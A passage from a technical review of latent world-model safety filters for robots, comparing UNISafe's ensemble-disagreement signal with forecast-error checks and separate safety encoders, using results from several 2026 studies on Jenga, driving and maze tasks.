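The hardware test used the game Jenga, in which the arm has to remove a block from a tower without knocking it over. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had ended in a collapse. The tower fell in 82% of replays with the ordinary filter but in only 8% with UNISafe. With four failures in 50 replays, UNISafe's true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. UNISafe replaced 19% of the actions, while the ordinary filter replaced 8%. Since every recording had ended in failure, the test doesn't measure how often UNISafe would disrupt a run that would have succeeded.

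### Whether disagreement tracks prediction error

UNISafe relies on the assumption that its ensemble disagrees where the world model's predictions are unreliable. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested this assumption on a different kind of world model. Five networks with different starting weights learned to predict how a simulated running robot's actions would change the features of its camera images. All five used features from the same frozen image network, DINOv2.

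Vakalis ran the same actions from the same starting points in the simulator and in each network, then compared the networks' disagreement with their prediction error. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the cases by disagreement gave the same order as ranking them by error, and 0 would mean no relation. The correlation was 0.678 for cases from the task policy and 0.027 (95% interval −0.029 to 0.080) for cases from random behaviour. In a follow-up test, the relation weakened as either the starting situation or the actions became less like those of the task policy.

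This result is direct evidence about the signal that UNISafe uses, but only indirect evidence about its filter. The study had no safety labels, alarm threshold or fallback, and it used a different world model. A correlation near zero also doesn't show whether disagreement was generally high or low for random behaviour. A filter would reject all the random actions, including those with the worst predictions, if every score were above its threshold, but it would rely on all those predictions if every score were below it.

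The finding is still a concern for UNISafe because its fallback learns by trying many actions inside the world model, including ones the task policy would rarely choose. This search favours actions with a high predicted value, but some of those predictions may be high only because the world model is wrong, and ensemble disagreement may be too low to rule those actions out.

Another part of the study suggests that the five networks shared an error. Vakalis measured how well image features revealed the effect of short actions on the robot's speed. Features of the real later images explained about 39% of the variation in this effect, so the frozen features contained some of the information. The networks' predicted features explained only between roughly zero and 6%, so the networks must have lost that information when predicting the next state. All five predicted almost no change in speed, so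 their predictions would differ little from one another.

Disagreement was more informative for two other kinds of world model, with correlations of 0.776 and 0.417. Adding a measure of distance from the training data, which had helped slightly with the original five networks, lowered these correlations to 0.756 and 0.388. A combined score that helps with one family of models may therefore be less informative than disagreement alone for another.

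### Errors the whole ensemble can share

UNISafe's ensemble members start from different random weights, but they learn from the same dataset, and the same frozen encoder produces both the latent states they receive as inputs and the next states they learn to predict. They could therefore share errors caused by a gap in the data, by a change in physics that leaves the inputs looking familiar, or by information that the encoder discarded.

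Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested UNISafe on a change in physics. They trained a world model on 1,500 ordinary drives, then added a slippery region where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's disagreement score stayed low across the map, and the car hit an obstacle. We should expect this if every ensemble member has learned the old speed, because from a familiar position and steering command they would all predict the same movement, which is too short. This is a clear case of confident failure, although the test lies outside what Seo and colleagues claimed for the filter, since they explicitly assume that no unknown disturbances occur.

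Long forecasts may also hide errors. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied the same general type of world model as UNISafe, also with a separate ensemble, on four simulated control tasks. When forecasts started from unfamiliar states, the ensemble members disagreed strongly at first, but their disagreement soon fell to its usual level. The predictions had drifted towards familiar latent states, where the members agreed, but the predicted body positions were still wrong.

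An early spike in disagreement may be enough for UNISafe to treat a forecast as unsafe, because $V$ keeps the forecast's lowest margin. But Berger and colleagues found that in forecasts from familiar states, physical errors also built up while disagreement stayed low throughout. No spike would then lower the value. UNISafe could have this problem because it learns from forecasts of up to 20 steps for the car and 30 for the arm.

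### Checking the forecast against the next observation

Cao and Bansal's own filter measures the world model's error directly. At each step, it compares the latent state that the model predicted, $\hat z_t$, with the state $z_t$ that the encoder infers from the new observation:

$$e_t = \lVert z_t-\hat z_t\rVert.$$

The filter uses recent prediction errors to set a radius around the next predicted state, then uses the lowest value of $V$ within that radius to decide whether to accept the action. For example, the predicted state might have a value of 0.2. If recent errors are small, the lowest value within the radius might be 0.15, and the filter accepts the action. If they are large, the radius is larger and the lowest value might be −0.1, so the fallback takes over.

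The radius adapts during the run. If the target is for errors to exceed the radius on 10% of steps, the radius starts at the 90th percentile of past errors. With an adjustment rate of 0.05, one error above the radius moves it to the 94.5th percentile, while a step without one moves it back by only half a percentile point. A fixed upper limit on the radius keeps the search from spreading to latent states that may not correspond to anything real.

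On the slippery map, the measured error rose when the car entered the region, and the filter steered it away from the obstacle. Cao and Bansal also report significantly fewer failures than with earlier latent filters, both in simulation and on hardware. Like the lander's dynamics model, this filter depends on observed outcomes, so it can respond only after the car has moved unexpectedly.

The comparison also depends on the encoder. If the encoder discards an obstacle, the obstacle can be missing from both the predicted and observed states, so the error stays small.

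### A separate encoder for safety

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, show that a world model's encoder can discard an obstacle that is visible in the camera images. In their simulated maze, a planner steers a ball past a block to a goal. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The encoder gave both scenes almost identical latent states, and a filter using those states made the same decision for both scenes in every pair.

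An ensemble using those latent states would very probably miss the difference too, because its members would receive almost the same input for both scenes.

Mootz and colleagues compared this filter with two alternatives. One added safety labels to the world model's training. The other used a separate encoder trained only to predict whether actions were safe. They calibrated all three filters to accept about 2% of dangerous actions.

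| Encoder used by the filter | Scene pairs told apart | Dangerous actions accepted | Block collisions accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| World model's own | 0% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model's, with safety labels | 10% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate | 86% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

Calibration made the overall missed-hazard rates almost equal, as intended, but the filters differ greatly in how often they miss collisions with the block. The filter on the world model's own encoder met the 2% target mainly by catching wall collisions, which it could predict from the ball's position and speed. It still missed about one in seven collisions with the block.

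The separate encoder also made the filter less disruptive. The ball reached the goal as often as with no filter, while the share of runs that ended against the block fell from 11% to 1% and wall collisions fell from 37% to 6%. The other two filters reduced wall collisions to 1% or less, but they stopped the ball short of its goal in more than 60% of the runs where the goal was reachable.

This is evidence for using a separate representation, but the study didn't test a distribution shift. The block's position varied the same way in training and testing. Both encoders learned from the same episodes and received the same camera images, so glare that hid the block would affect both. For comparison, Mootz and colleagues ran a filter that read the block's exact position from the simulator. It reached 74% of goals with no block collisions and 3% wall collisions. A real robot would need another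 source for that position, such as a range sensor.
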